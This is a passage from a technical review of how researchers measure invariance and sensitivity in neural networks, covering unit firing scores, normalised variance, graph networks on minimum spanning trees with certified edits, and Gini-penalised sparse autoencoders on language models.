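The same problem of scale arises inside a network. A *unit* is one of the numbers that a layer computes. A unit that always has the same value is perfectly invariant but useless.

Goodfellow, Le and colleagues (2009), in *Measuring Invariances in Deep Networks*, dealt with this by comparing two firing rates. A unit "fires" when its value exceeds a threshold, which they set separately for each unit so that it fires on about 1% of random inputs. They then took the inputs that excited the unit most, transformed them slightly and counted how often it still fired. The invariance score is

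$$S = \frac{L}{G_{\text{fire}}},$$

where $L$ is the firing rate on the transformed inputs (the local rate) and $G_{\text{fire}}$ is the rate on random inputs (the global rate). With the global rate at 1%, a unit that keeps firing under every transformation scores 100. A unit that always fires scores only 1, because both rates are 100%. Multiplying a unit's values by ten changes nothing, since the threshold moves with them.

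The networks were trained on unlabelled photographs of outdoor scenes, so there was no classification error to compare with the score. Goodfellow and colleagues tested the units on artificial striped patterns and on video, where the transformed inputs were the same patch up to five frames earlier or later. In a network with built-in tolerance to small shifts, the score for objects turning in depth rose from 10.7 in the first layer to 19.3 in the second. Networks in which nearly all units had learned the same function tended to score very low, which is some evidence that degenerate solutions do not produce high scores.

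A unit with a low global rate is selective, but not necessarily for anything useful. Goodfellow and colleagues also tried scoring units by how much information they carried about the categories of labelled images, but none of their networks scored well.

Quiroga, Torrents-Barrena and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance Measures for Neural Networks*, avoid thresholds. They put a unit's values in a grid with one row per image and one column per transformation, such as a rotation by a given angle. The variance within a row comes from transforming one image, and the variance within a column comes from changing the image. The *normalised variance* is

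$$NV = \frac{\text{average variance within rows}}{\text{average variance within columns}}.$$

A value of 0 means that the transformations have no effect on the unit, and a value of 1 means that they change its response as much as a change of image does. If a unit never varies, the formula gives zero divided by zero, and Quiroga and colleagues assign it the value 1 so that it does not count as invariant. The ratio is infinite if a unit varies under the transformations but not between the original images. For example, in a set of centred digits, a unit that responds only to the black border has the same value for every image until a shift moves part of a digit into the border.

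Normalised variance is closely related to the deformation response $D$. Both divide the effect of a transformation by the difference between images, and the average squared distance between two independent values is twice their variance. Normalised variance is computed for a single unit and does not further divide by the response to noise.

### Does each measure rise when training adds invariance?

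Quiroga and colleagues checked their measure, normalised variance, by training copies of a small convolutional network on MNIST and CIFAR-10 with increasingly varied rotations, changes of scale or shifts. They then measured every copy's invariance to the most varied set of transformations. Networks trained on more varied transformations should be more invariant, and normalised variance showed this, mainly in the final, fully connected layers. In many cases, the Goodfellow measure instead indicated less invariance after training with augmentation.

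This counts against the version of the Goodfellow measure that they tested, but perhaps not against the original. To save memory, they estimated each threshold by assuming that a unit's values follow a normal distribution, instead of finding the value that the unit exceeds on 1% of inputs. Where the assumption fails, the global rate is no longer 1%, and augmentation could change it. Their written formula also averages the local rate over the whole dataset, while Goodfellow and colleagues used only the inputs that excite a unit most. If the program follows that formula, it measures something quite different from the original. A unit that detects a face and keeps firing as the face turns would score only slightly higher for doing so, because most of the images in the average contain nothing that makes it fire.

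The check also assumes that a network becomes robust to a transformation by making its units invariant to it. Quiroga and colleagues acknowledge that the added invariance might appear only in the final layer.

### Robustness on categories never seen transformed

Jang, Zaidi and colleagues (2020), in *Robustness to Transformations Across Categories*, tested whether robust networks rely on invariant units. They trained a network on both transformed and untransformed images of some categories but only untransformed images of the rest, then tested it on transformed images of all the categories. If the units respond the same way to blurred and sharp images, for example, the network should also be robust on categories it has never seen blurred. If the network has instead learned to recognise blurred versions of particular categories, it should be robust only on those.

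The experiments used two convolutional networks, AlexNet on photographs of faces, with each person as a category, and ResNet-18 on ImageNet. The face tests used 12 transformations, including colour changes, blur and other filters, noise, thinning, and rotation by 90 or 180 degrees. ImageNet already contains objects in many colours and orientations, so the ImageNet tests used only blur, one other filter and two kinds of noise.

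When only a few categories appeared transformed in training, the networks recognised transformed images of those categories very well and failed on the others. When the number of such categories was close to one, accuracy on them was almost 100%. The networks had apparently learned to use the transformation as a clue, just as blur would identify a person if only that person's photographs were ever blurred. They tended to assign transformed images of the other categories to the few they had seen transformed. Testing those other categories exposed this hidden sensitivity. An ordinary robustness test on only the categories seen transformed in training would have given an excellent score to a network that was basing its answers on the change it was supposed to ignore.

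As more categories appeared transformed, robustness carried over better to the others, but how much better depended on the transformation. For colour changes, a few transformed categories were enough, partly because the networks already coped with such changes. Robustness to blur and similar filters also carried over well. Robustness to thinning carried over less well, and for the rotations, accuracy on the other categories rose by only a few percentage points. The improvement was slower on ImageNet than on faces, possibly because faces resemble one another more than ImageNet categories do.

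Jang and colleagues measured the units directly as well. If a unit's value is $a$ on the original image and $b$ on the transformed one, its invariance on that image is

$$h = 1 - \left|\frac{b-a}{b+a}\right|.$$

A unit whose value falls from 0.8 to 0.4 has $h = 0.67$, and one whose value falls to zero has $h = 0$. They averaged $h$ only over images for which the unit was active. A unit with the same high value on every image would still have $h = 1$, but they checked that units were typically active on only 1% to 20% of images.

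They set the threshold for counting a unit as "active" by experiment, choosing the highest value at which switching off all inactive units reduced accuracy by about 1%. The same method showed that Goodfellow and colleagues' 1% rule was too strict, because the networks' accuracy depended substantially on activity that the rule excludes.

For every transformation, accuracy on the categories never seen transformed rose with the invariance of the units, but networks could classify the familiar categories accurately without that invariance. In the networks that recognized familiar categories under rotation, some units responded mainly to rotated images, others mainly to upright ones, and many fell in between. A network can therefore give the same label before and after a rotation while much of its internal representation changes. Still, training with every category transformed increased the invariance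 of the units for all 12 transformations, so the assumption behind the check by Quiroga and colleagues is reasonable, though it is weakest for rotations.

### What the denominator can hide

Any ratio of two responses can improve because its denominator grew. This happened in the experiments by Petrini and colleagues. As they increased the number of training images, the noise response always rose, while the deformation response rose in some cases and fell in others. The ratio $R$ still fell in all cases once there were about a thousand training images. $R$ can therefore fall even when a network responds *more* to deformations than before, and detecting this requires the separate values of $D$ and $G$.

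The ratio can also get worse because a network has become more resistant to noise. Suppose noise training lowers $G$ from 0.4 to 0.1 for the original network in the invented example, while $D$ stays at 0.2. The network's relative sensitivity to deformations rises from 0.5 to 2, although its response to deformations hasn't changed. This matters for the adversarially trained networks that Tramèr and colleagues studied, because that training reduces the response to small edits in general. Petrini and colleagues suggested training networks against the worst smooth deformations to see whether they become more stable in relative terms, but did not try it.

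A picture of a 3 is still a 3 after a slight deformation or with faint random noise added, so $R$ compares the network's responses to two answer-preserving edits. The noise response indicates how steep the network is on average over all directions, very few of which lead from one digit to another. A network could therefore have a low $R$ and still classify a picture as a 3 after someone had redrawn 20 of its pixels to turn the 3 into a 5.

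$D$ and normalised variance divide by the difference between a network's responses to unrelated images. This comes closer to measuring sensitivity to class differences, because two random images usually belong to different classes. But they also differ in background, brightness and much else, so a unit that responds only to brightness can have a large denominator. A feature that determines the class in only a few cases also has little effect on an average over all pairs of images.

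## Graph networks trained to ignore attached material

An average over unrelated images gives little information about the edits that change a correct answer. In some tasks, researchers can test those edits directly because a short program can compute the correct answer before and after any change. Dong and Qin used one such task, finding the minimum spanning tree of a graph, to test whether training a network to ignore harmless additions to a graph also makes it ignore additions that change the correct answer.

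### The minimum spanning tree

Suppose a company wants to connect four towns, A, B, C and D, by cable as cheaply as possible. A cable would cost 1 between A and B, 2 between B and C, 3 between C and D, and 4 between A and C. The cheapest set of cables that connects all the towns is A–B, B–C and C–D, which costs 6 in total and is called the *minimum spanning tree*. The cable A–C would be wasted because A and C are already connected through B.

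In graph terms, the towns are vertices, the possible cables are edges and the costs are weights. If no two weights are equal, a connected graph has only one minimum spanning tree, and an edge is outside it exactly when it is the heaviest edge on some loop. A–C is outside the tree because it is the heaviest edge on the loop A–B–C, while C–D is in the tree because it lies on no loop. The network's task is to label every edge as inside or outside the tree.

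### Three edits whose effect is certain

The answer-preserving edit attaches a second graph through a single new edge. Suppose a cable costing 1.5 connects two more towns, E and F, and the company adds a cable from D to E. No loop can cross D–E because there is no other route back, so the edit creates no new loop through any of the old edges. They all keep their labels, whatever the new cables cost. An edge that lies on no loop, like D–E, is called a *bridge*.

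The matched control attaches the same kind of graph through two edges. Suppose the company connects A to E at a cost of 0.5 and C to F at 0.7. This creates the loop A–E–F–C–B–A, whose most expensive edge is B–C, so B–C is no longer in the tree.

Dong and Qin prove that such an attachment can change the label of at most one old edge. Let the original graph have $n$ vertices and the attached one $m$. An edge outside either graph's own tree is still the heaviest on its old loop, so it stays out. This leaves the two trees and the two connecting edges, which together have

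$$(n-1)+(m-1)+2 = n+m$$

edges. A tree on $n+m$ vertices has one edge fewer, so these edges contain exactly one loop, and the new tree drops the heaviest edge on it. If that edge is new, no old label changes. In that case the program discards the example and draws another, until Kruskal's algorithm, a standard exact method for finding the tree, confirms that an old label has changed.

The other answer-changing edit lowers the weight of an existing edge and attaches nothing. It picks an edge outside the tree and lowers its weight below that of the heaviest edge on the tree path between its two ends. For example, if A–C drops from 4 to 1.5, B–C becomes the heaviest edge on the loop A–B–C. A–C then replaces B–C in the tree, and no other label changes.

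| Old edge (weight) | Original | Attached by one bridge | Attached by two edges | A–C lowered to 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–B (1) | in | in | in | in |
| B–C (2) | in | in | **out** | **out** |
| C–D (3) | in | in | in | in |
| A–C (4) | out | out | out | **in** |

These are *certified edits* because a proof or an exact algorithm establishes their effect on the answer. They need no human judges, unlike the redrawn digits of Tramèr and colleagues or the paired dialogue edits of Niu and Bansal.

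### Why researchers train for this invariance

Bevilacqua, Nikiforou and colleagues (2023), in *Neural Algorithmic Reasoning with Causal Regularisation*, developed the kind of training that Dong and Qin examine. They trained networks to carry out standard algorithms step by step, and observed that many different inputs lead an algorithm to take the same next step. Bubble sort, for example, compares neighbouring numbers and swaps them if they are out of order, so it starts by swapping 2 and 1 on both 2, 1, 3 and 2, 1, 5, 3. Their method, Hint-ReLIC, trains the network to represent the shared step the same way on both inputs. For minimum spanning trees, it creates the second input by adding a graph that isn't connected to the original.

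Networks trained this way were more accurate on inputs larger than those in training. The score rose from 91.18% to 96.01% for Kruskal's algorithm and from 32.12% to 95.16% for heapsort, a sorting method. Bevilacqua and colleagues point out that an insertion can change the next step. Given the list 2, 5, 1, 3, bubble sort first compares 2 with 5 and doesn't swap them. But they evaluated the networks only by accuracy and did not test whether the networks still respond to such insertions.

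Attaching extra material to a graph can make a network change labels it had right, which is the fault such training is meant to cure. Dong and Qin trained a graph transformer, a network that lets every part of a graph exchange information directly with every other part, on a million graphs of 16 vertices. They then used a bridge to attach another 64-vertex graph to each 64-vertex graph that the network had labelled perfectly. The network changed at least one old label in 53.3% to 65.9% of cases, depending on the training run, and every such change is provably an error. Leaving out the bridge made almost no difference, so the mere presence of extra material disturbed the network.

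Much of this comes from the size of the combined graphs, which had eight times as many vertices as a training graph. But at the training size, when the original and attached graphs had 16 vertices between them, the network still changed an old label on 0.26% to 0.45% of the graphs it had labelled perfectly.

### What the training gained and lost

Dong and Qin next compared several training objectives, with three runs of each. Standard training used only unedited graphs. The invariance objectives also used, for each graph $G$, a version $G'$ with an equally large graph attached by a bridge. The fullest of them minimised

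$$\ell(G) + \ell(G') + \lambda\, D(p_G,\, p_{G'}),$$

where $\ell$ measures the error in the edge labels, $p_G$ and $p_{G'}$ are the label probabilities that the network gives to the old edges in the two versions, and $D$ measures how far apart those probabilities are. With $\lambda = 0$ there is no penalty, and the network simply learns from correctly labelled examples of both kinds. A penalty-only objective leaves out $\ell(G')$. A contrastive objective, modelled on Hint-ReLIC, also leaves it out and acts on the network's internal code, which should be more similar for the same edge in $G$ and $G'$ than for different edges. No objective included an attachment that changed the answer.

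The main test attached 16-vertex graphs to other 16-vertex graphs, using 10,000 bridge pairs and 1,000 two-edge pairs. A *violation* is a bridge pair on which the network changes any of its old labels. A network responds to an answer-changing edit if it changes its label for at least one edge whose correct label changed. The figures are averages over the three runs.

| Training of the graph transformer | Violations | Response to two-edge attachment | Response to lowered weight |
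|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 2.91% | 97.6% | 99.5% |
| Labelled attachments, no penalty | 0.94% | 76.9% | 99.6% |
| Labelled attachments, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.74% | 72.6% | 99.6% |
| Labelled attachments, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.56% | 68.9% | 99.5% |
| Penalty only, $\lambda = 1$ | 0.84% | 73.9% | 99.6% |
| Penalty only, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.52% | 66.0% | 99.5% |
| Contrastive, $\lambda = 1$ | 2.02% | 79.0% | 99.5% |
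| Contrastive, $\lambda = 10$ | 0.91% | 69.4% | 99.5% |

Accuracy on unedited graphs barely changed, with every version scoring between 0.9981 and 0.9987 out of 1. Every form of invariance training was an improvement by the two usual measures, accuracy and violations. But the response to two-edge attachments fell by about 19 to 32 percentage points. When a network had labelled the original graph perfectly but failed to respond to the attachment, it kept the one old edge that it should have removed from the tree.

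How bad this is depends on how often attachments change the answer. With labelled attachments and $\lambda = 10$, violations fell by 2.35 points and the two-edge response by 28.7. If each violation and each missed response counts as one error, the trained network makes fewer errors only when less than about 8% of attachments change the answer.

### A joint score that reports a free improvement

A careful evaluator might include an answer-changing test and still miss a loss of sensitivity if the test used only lowered weights. A natural joint score is the share of perfectly labelled graphs on which the network keeps every old label after a bridge attachment and gives both new labels correctly after a weight edit. With only lowered weights, that score was 97.0% after standard training and 98.9% after training with labelled attachments and $\lambda = 10$. The evaluator would report that robustness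 had improved and sensitivity had been preserved.

Almost all of the rise comes from a drop in violations, from about 2.3% to 0.3% of the perfectly labelled graphs. On graphs it had labelled perfectly, the same trained network responded to only 68.9% of two-edge attachments, so a joint score built on those attachments could not have been higher than 69%.

The weight edits were small enough to be a fair test. On perfectly labelled graphs, every transformer still responded at least 99.0% of the time to the third of edits that put the weight below the level needed to change the tree by the smallest margin. The trained networks still responded reliably to weight changes inside the original graph, but had partly lost their response to material attached to it.

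### Testing whether the loss is due to chance

Every network received the same 1,000 two-edge pairs, so Dong and Qin could compare networks pair by pair. They used McNemar's test, which considers only the pairs on which exactly one of the two networks responds. If training has made no difference, the standard network should be the one that responds on about half of those pairs.

In one run with labelled attachments and $\lambda = 10$, only the standard network responded on 326 pairs, and only the trained network responded on 11. Across all 21 comparisons (seven objectives, three runs each), the standard network alone responded on 179 to 354 pairs and the trained network alone on 6 to 16. After correction for the number of comparisons, the probability of a split this uneven arising by chance was below $10^{-36}$ in every comparison.

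Part of the imbalance was unavoidable, because the standard network in that run missed only 24 pairs, so the trained network had few chances to respond alone. The test rules out an unlucky sample of graphs as the explanation but not an unlucky training run, although the loss appeared in all three runs of every objective.

The same comparison on weight edits was nearly even. In the run with the 326–11 split, both networks had labelled more than 9,500 graphs perfectly before the edit. After the edit, only the standard network got both new labels right on 50 of these graphs, and only the trained network did on 28. The one difference that remained significant after correction was in a different comparison and favoured the trained network.

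### Which part of the training is responsible

The two-edge response fell to 76.9% without the penalty, when the network only learned from graphs with correct labels. It also fell, to 73.9%, with the penalty alone at $\lambda = 1$, when the network never saw labels for the attached graphs. So neither the penalty nor those labels are necessary for the drop, although a larger $\lambda$ made it worse in all three kinds of training.

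For all the objectives, every attachment in the training data preserved the answer, so nothing penalised a network for responding less to attached material in general.

Dong and Qin did not identify how the networks do this. A network might mark the attached region in its internal representation, or pass less information across the new edges. The networks may also have used size as a clue. Every 32-vertex graph in the invariance training consisted of two halves that did not affect each other's labels, and the two-edge pairs in the test also had 32 vertices. If so, they would resemble the face recognition networks of Jang and colleagues, which learned to use blur as a clue to identity.

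How much invariance a network gains is a poor predictor of how much sensitivity it loses. Contrastive training with $\lambda = 1$ removed less than a third of the violations, but the two-edge response fell to 79.0%.

This is clearer in a *message-passing network*, where information travels only between neighbouring vertices, one edge at a time. A separate graph with no connecting edge therefore cannot affect the network's labels, which is one reason Dong and Qin trained with bridges. With standard training, the network had violations on 8.30% of bridge pairs and responded to 82.5% of two-edge attachments. Training with labelled attachments at $\lambda = 1$ lowered violations only to 7.29%, while the two-edge response fell to 75.1%, a significant loss in all three runs. The response to weight edits stayed at about 98%. At $\lambda = 10$, violations were still 7.26% and the two-edge response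 was 64.4%, and both the response to weight edits and the accuracy also fell.

### Larger graphs

On 64-vertex graphs with 64-vertex attachments, the harm to the graph transformer was visible without a matched control. The networks had trained on 16-vertex graphs, and after invariance training they labelled at most 121 of 10,000 larger graphs perfectly in any run, so these figures cover all pairs.

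| Measure at 64 vertices | Standard training | Range over the invariance objectives |
|---|---|---|
| Violations | 76.2% | 53.8–65.4% |
| Response to two-edge attachment | 69.7% | 33.9–54.6% |
| Response to lowered weight | 95.3% | 84.0–89.8% |
| Accuracy score per edge (1 is perfect) | 0.960–0.964 | 0.761–0.942 |

Bevilacqua and colleagues measured accuracy on larger inputs, which would have revealed a problem in this case. Their own networks became more accurate on larger inputs, and Dong and Qin's results do not show that Hint-ReLIC suppresses sensitivity. The contrastive objective copies the form of Hint-ReLIC's loss, but it acts on the final code for each edge instead of the algorithm's intermediate steps, and it trains with bridges instead of separate graphs.

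### Running the network one block at a time

The task may force the trade-off, so that any network that ignores harmless attachments must also miss some consequential ones. Dong and Qin tested this by changing how they ran a trained network, without changing its weights.

A *block* is a piece of a graph that stays connected when any single vertex is removed and can't be enlarged without losing that property. In the cable example, the triangle A–B–C is one block and the edge C–D is another. Every loop lies within a single block, so whether an edge belongs to the minimum spanning tree depends only on the edges in its own block.

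*Blockwise execution* uses this fact. A standard search finds the blocks, and the program gives each one to the network as a separate input, with its own copy of any vertex shared with another block. The network scores the edges in each block. Since a bridge lies on no loop, the program puts every bridge in the tree by rule, and then combines the results.

Attaching a graph by a bridge adds new blocks but leaves the old ones unchanged. The network therefore receives the same inputs for the old edges and gives them the same labels. Attaching it by two edges instead creates a loop through old and new material, which merges blocks. In the example, A, B, C, E and F become one block, and the network's input includes the whole new loop.

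Blockwise execution of the standard network lowered violations from 2.91% to zero. The response to two-edge attachments was 98.1%, compared with 97.6% under normal execution, and the difference was not significant in any run. The response to weight edits stayed at 99.5%, and accuracy was essentially the same. The task therefore does not force the trade-off between invariance and sensitivity. The weights from standard training already support both when the program controls which parts of the graph the network processes together.

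These results count as evidence mainly because the 16-vertex graphs often divide into several blocks. On average, their largest block contains 83.5% of the vertices. The 64-vertex graphs are almost always a single block, so running the network blockwise on them does little more than score the original graph and the attached graph separately.

Restricting information flow inside the network was less effective. Dong and Qin tried preventing attention, the transformer's exchange of information, between parts of the graph in different blocks, along with two related restrictions. At 64 vertices, this left violations on 5.7% to 8.9% of pairs. One reason is that two blocks can share a vertex, and the network's code for that vertex can carry information between them. On small graphs, the attention restriction sometimes increased violations. With 8-vertex graphs and 8-vertex attachments, they rose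 from 0.87% to 2.02%, probably because the restriction disturbed a computation the network had learned without it.

Blockwise execution removed the remaining violations in the invariance-trained transformers but restored only part of the lost response. At $\lambda = 10$, the two-edge response rose from 68.9% to 73.4% with labelled attachments, still about 25 points below the standard network, and from 66.0% to 74.8% with the penalty alone. Most of the loss is therefore in the weights, and keeping separate blocks apart does not repair it.

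Dong and Qin also tested a second task, finding the shortest path from one vertex to every other. The blocks are not fully independent in this task, because each needs to know how far its entry point is from the start, so the program passes that distance along. On 6.5% to 6.6% of the graphs it had solved perfectly, an ordinary network changed an answer that provably should have stayed the same. A network trained to work blockwise never did this, and it responded to 93.6% to 98.0% of the attachments that shortened a path. But it got all the affected vertices right in only 86.8% to 94.7% of cases, so the guarantee covers invariance but not correctness.

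Blockwise execution has limited use as a general remedy because it requires knowing in advance how the problem divides into independent parts. For spanning trees, knowing this division is already a good part of the solution. Few tasks outside graph algorithms come with such a division.

### How far the result reaches

All the graphs come from one random generator, and the training edits are always attachments by a single bridge. The two answer-changing edits also differ in more than whether they attach something. A weight edit leaves the graph at 16 vertices, while an attachment doubles that number. The connecting edges in the two-edge pairs have weights between 0 and 1, while other edges have weights between 0 and 10, because light connections push out an old edge more often. For the two-edge pairs, the program also keeps only the draws in which an old label changes, and it starts from different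 original graphs than it does for the bridge pairs.

These differences do not explain away the loss, since the standard network responded to 97.6% of the same two-edge pairs. But they make it uncertain why only one control detected the loss. Dong and Qin therefore claim that the choice of control changed the conclusion in their experiment, and leave open which difference between the controls was responsible. The program discarded two-edge attachments that left every old label unchanged. Testing the trained networks on these could help settle the question by showing whether the networks still distinguish two-edge attachments that change old labels from those that do not, or have become less responsive to both.

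The obvious remedy is to include certified answer-changing attachments in the training data, but Dong and Qin did not try it. Work on dialogue models offers some encouragement. Niu and Bansal found that training on all their kinds of edit together improved performance on ordinary inputs more than training on one kind at a time. Even if the remedy made the network respond to two-edge attachments again, it might still ignore kinds of answer-changing attachment that were not in the training data, such as graphs joined at three or more points.

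## Sparse autoencoders trained to respond evenly to small text changes

Dong and Qin's graph networks lost sensitivity because training pushed them to ignore attached material. Training can also discourage this loss. In *A Symmetry-Matching Approach to Blind-Spot Reduction in Sparse Autoencoders*, Balogh (2026) penalized sparse autoencoders for responding much less to some edits than to others. The penalty is meant to remove blind spots, such as failing to register that "the patient received 3 doses" has become "the patient received 8 doses".

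The penalty measures only how evenly a network responds, so a network that responds equally weakly to every edit counts as perfectly even. Balogh therefore reports several other measures, which don't all support the same conclusion.

### Reading a language model through a sparse code

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers. The list for one position in the text, at one stage of processing, is a *hidden state*. Its individual numbers are hard to interpret because each tends to play a part in representing many unrelated things. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small separate network that translates the hidden state $h$ into another list $z$, the *code*, in which most numbers should be zero. It then uses the code to produce a reconstruction $\hat h$ of the hidden state. Training minimises

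$$\|h-\hat h\|^2 + \lambda_1\|z\|_1,$$

where the first term is the reconstruction error and the second adds up the absolute values in the code, which pushes most of them to zero. Researchers hope that each number in the code, or *feature*, will correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a negation.

Balogh trained such autoencoders on three language models: OpenAI's GPT-2 small, Google's Gemma 2 2B and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 3B. The models' hidden states contain 768 to 2,304 numbers, and every code contains 4,096. The codes were not always very sparse; in one comparison, the standard autoencoder used 35% of its features at a time on GPT-2, 17% on Qwen 2.5 and 7% on Gemma 2.

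The language models did not change during this training, so any gain or loss of sensitivity affects the autoencoder's code, which a researcher or a monitoring program might read, and not the models' answers.

### An inequality index as a training penalty

To measure the response to an edit, Balogh takes the hidden state at the last token (word or piece of a word) of the original sentence and of the edited one, and encodes both. The response for pair $i$ is

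$$D_i = \frac{\|z_i' - z_i\|}{\|z_i\|},$$

where $z_i$ is the code of the original and $z_i'$ the code of the edited sentence. (A tiny constant in the denominator prevents division by zero.) A response of 0.1 means that the code moved by a tenth of its own length.

The test set has 600 pairs in sixteen edit families. Six general families, with 50 pairs each, cover typos, synonyms, negations, number swaps, swaps of neighbouring words, and semantic substitutions such as "cat" to "dog". Ten medical families, with 30 pairs each, cover changes such as left to right, mild to severe, and milligrams to grams.

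The penalty is the *Gini coefficient*, which economists use to measure inequality of income. For responses with mean $\bar D$, it is half the average gap between two responses, divided by that mean:

$$V = \frac{\text{average of } |D_i-D_j| \text{ over all } i \text{ and } j}{2\bar D}.$$

If four pairs have responses 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, the mean is 0.2. There are 16 combinations of $i$ and $j$, counting both orders and each response with itself. Six of them compare the large response with a small one, a gap of 0.4, and the other ten have no gap, so the average gap is $6 \times 0.4/16 = 0.15$. Dividing by $2 \times 0.2 = 0.4$ gives $V = 0.375$. If all four responses shrink tenfold, the average gap and the mean also shrink tenfold, so $V$ is still 0.375.

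| Responses | Mean | $V$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.375 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.375 |
| 0.2, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 0.01, 0.01, 0.01, 0.01 | 0.01 | 0 |

The last row has the best possible score and the weakest responses. If the code never changes, the formula gives zero divided by zero. Balogh sets $V$ to 0 in this case, so a constant code gets a perfect score. Quiroga and colleagues made the opposite choice for their normalised variance.

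The full training loss adds $\lambda_2$ times the average $V$ over a sample of edit families to the two terms above. The reconstruction term rules out a constant code, because the decoder could not recover different hidden states from it. But the term does little to prevent smaller losses of information. If two sentences differ by one word and their hidden states are nearly the same, a code that omits the difference can reconstruct both almost as well as one that includes it.

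Balogh warns that a uniformly insensitive system could still have a low $V$. The study therefore also reports the *lower-tail response*, the mean of the smallest fifth of the responses. This measure would reveal the insensitivity in the last row of the table above.

### Did the weak responses rise?

The main comparison is between the standard autoencoder and one trained with the penalty (the *regularised* autoencoder), with three training runs of each on every language model. The table gives the average changes. *Absolute displacement* is $\|z_i'-z_i\|$, the distance the code moves before dividing by the code's length.

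| Model | Change in $V$ | Change in lower-tail response | Change in lower-tail absolute displacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | −0.292 | +0.056 | +5.4 |
| Gemma 2 | −0.232 | +0.130 | +10.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 | −0.243 | +0.132 | +2.5 |

The table reports the lower tail of both $D$ and absolute displacement because shorter codes alone can raise $D$, while longer codes alone can raise absolute displacement. A change in code length alone would not easily explain a rise in both, and both rose in all sixteen families on all three models. With the penalty, the share of pairs below the cutoff for the standard autoencoder's weakest fifth fell from 20% to 0% on GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5 and to 5.5% on Gemma 2.

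Two other training methods, one that changes how the autoencoder enforces sparsity and one that penalises the length of the code's description, left $V$ and the lower-tail response within 0.001 of the standard values. Balogh also trained two autoencoders from the same starting point on the same data in the same order, with the penalty on negations as the only difference. On GPT-2, $V$ for negations was 0.233 without the penalty and 0.0009 with it. The corresponding values for Qwen 2.5 were 0.113 and 0.0008, which leaves little doubt that the penalty causes the evenness.

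Balogh then checked the mean response of each general family, under the heading "Sensitivity increase, not suppression".

| Edit family | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negation | +58% | +79% | +34% |
| Typo | +21% | +219% | +18% |
| Synonym | +17% | +52% | +7% |
| Number swap | +7% | +154% | +21% |
| Semantic substitution | 0% | +20% | +8% |
| Word order | +34% | +30% | +18% |

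The mean rose for 17 of the 18 families and fell for none. This rules out the simplest bad outcome, in which the autoencoder reaches a low $V$ by responding less to everything. Some pairs within a family could still have fallen, since a rise in the others would hide this in the mean.

The extra movement in the code also does not always carry over to the reconstructed hidden states. When Balogh decoded the codes and measured how far these states moved, the lower tail rose by 0.068 on Gemma 2 and 0.041 on Qwen 2.5, but by only 0.0004 on GPT-2.

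### Dividing by the change in the hidden state

Some edits disturb the language model much more than others, even within one family. To allow for this, Balogh defines the *input-normalised gain*, which divides the relative change in the code by the relative change in the hidden state that feeds it:

$$g_i = \frac{\|z_i'-z_i\|\,/\,\|z_i\|}{\|h_i'-h_i\|\,/\,\|h_i\|}.$$

Suppose a hidden state has length 50 and an edit moves it by 2, a change of 4%. If the code has length 20 and moves by 1, it changes by 5%, so the gain is $5/4 = 1.25$ and the code slightly amplifies the edit. A gain below 1 means the code damps it.

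Balogh reports two results on gain, each for a different autoencoder. The first is for a variant trained to equalise the gains instead of the raw responses. Its $V$ computed on gain rounds to zero for all six general families on all three models. Balogh cites this as support for the view that the method doesn't depend on all the edits in a family disturbing the language model equally. But the result shows only that training can equalise the gains when that is its target. It doesn't cover the main variant's gains, and the gain-trained variant's raw responses were uneven. On Gemma 2 number swaps, for instance, its raw $V$ was 0.469, against 0.305 for the standard autoencoder.

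The second result concerns the main variant, which produced the rising responses in both tables above. The mean of its lowest fifth of gains fell on every model, by 0.159 on GPT-2, 0.152 on Gemma 2 and 0.108 on Qwen 2.5. The paper lists this in a single column, describes it as a stricter variant of the main effect, and discusses it little further.

The fall in the mean gain of the lowest fifth limits the claim that sensitivity increased. The language model is frozen, so the denominator of $g_i$ is the same for both autoencoders. If the response $D_i$ had risen for every pair, every gain would have risen, and so would the mean of the lowest fifth. Because that mean fell, the code must respond less than before to at least some of the edits.

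An invented family of two pairs shows how this can happen while every other measure improves.

| | Change in hidden state | Standard response | Standard gain | Regularised response | Regularised gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pair 1 | 2% | 3% | 1.5 | 8% | 4.0 |
| Pair 2 | 10% | 12% | 1.2 | 8% | 0.8 |

The mean response rises from 7.5% to 8%, the weakest response rises from 3% to 8%, and $V$ falls from 0.3 to zero. But the response to the second pair falls by a third, and the lowest gain drops from 1.2 to 0.8. If edits disturb the hidden states unequally, equal responses require the smallest gains for the edits that affect the language model most. The disturbances in Balogh's data varied widely, with a standard deviation within a family that ranged from about a fifth of the mean to more than the mean.

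It is unclear how much harm this does. On GPT-2 and Qwen 2.5, no pair ended up below the old cutoff for weak responses, which Balogh set out to eliminate, so the pairs that lost response probably started with strong responses and kept moderate ones. Still, the penalty partly redistributes sensitivity, so "sensitivity increase" is accurate for family averages and the weakest pairs, but "not suppression" is too strong a claim about all the edits.

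### Two accounts of the number swaps

The paper gives two conflicting accounts of how the penalty changed the mean response to number swaps on Gemma 2. In the text on number swaps, the mean is essentially unchanged, at 0.073 before the penalty and 0.075 after it, while the lower-tail response roughly doubles from 0.035 to 0.074. In the table of mean responses by family, the mean rises from 0.093 to 0.236, the 154% increase shown above.

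The values of $V$ also disagree. In the first account, $V$ falls from 0.287 to 0.004. In a table that compares training methods, it falls from 0.305 to 0.156, and another table, for an autoencoder trained on all six families at once, gives 0.000. Balogh trained several versions of each autoencoder, which may explain the differences, but the paper doesn't reconcile the figures.

The two accounts describe different changes, so an average of them would match neither. The first implies that the mean of the other four fifths of the responses fell from about 0.083 to 0.075, so the weak responses rose partly at the expense of the strong ones, much as in the invented family. In the second, the average response more than doubled, so the weak responses could rise without the strong ones falling.

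### New edit families and real clinical reports

Balogh tested whether the autoencoders had learned something general, or only to respond to the edits they trained on, by using 72 edit families that were not part of training. Of these, 54 were new examples of familiar kinds of edit, and the lower-tail response rose by 0.016 on GPT-2, 0.026 on Gemma 2 and 0.036 on Qwen 2.5. The other 18 had no mechanical overlap with the training families, and the response rose by 0.026, 0.033 and 0.040 on the same models. Balogh describes these gains as of the same order of magnitude as those on the trained families, though they are between about a fifth and a half as large.

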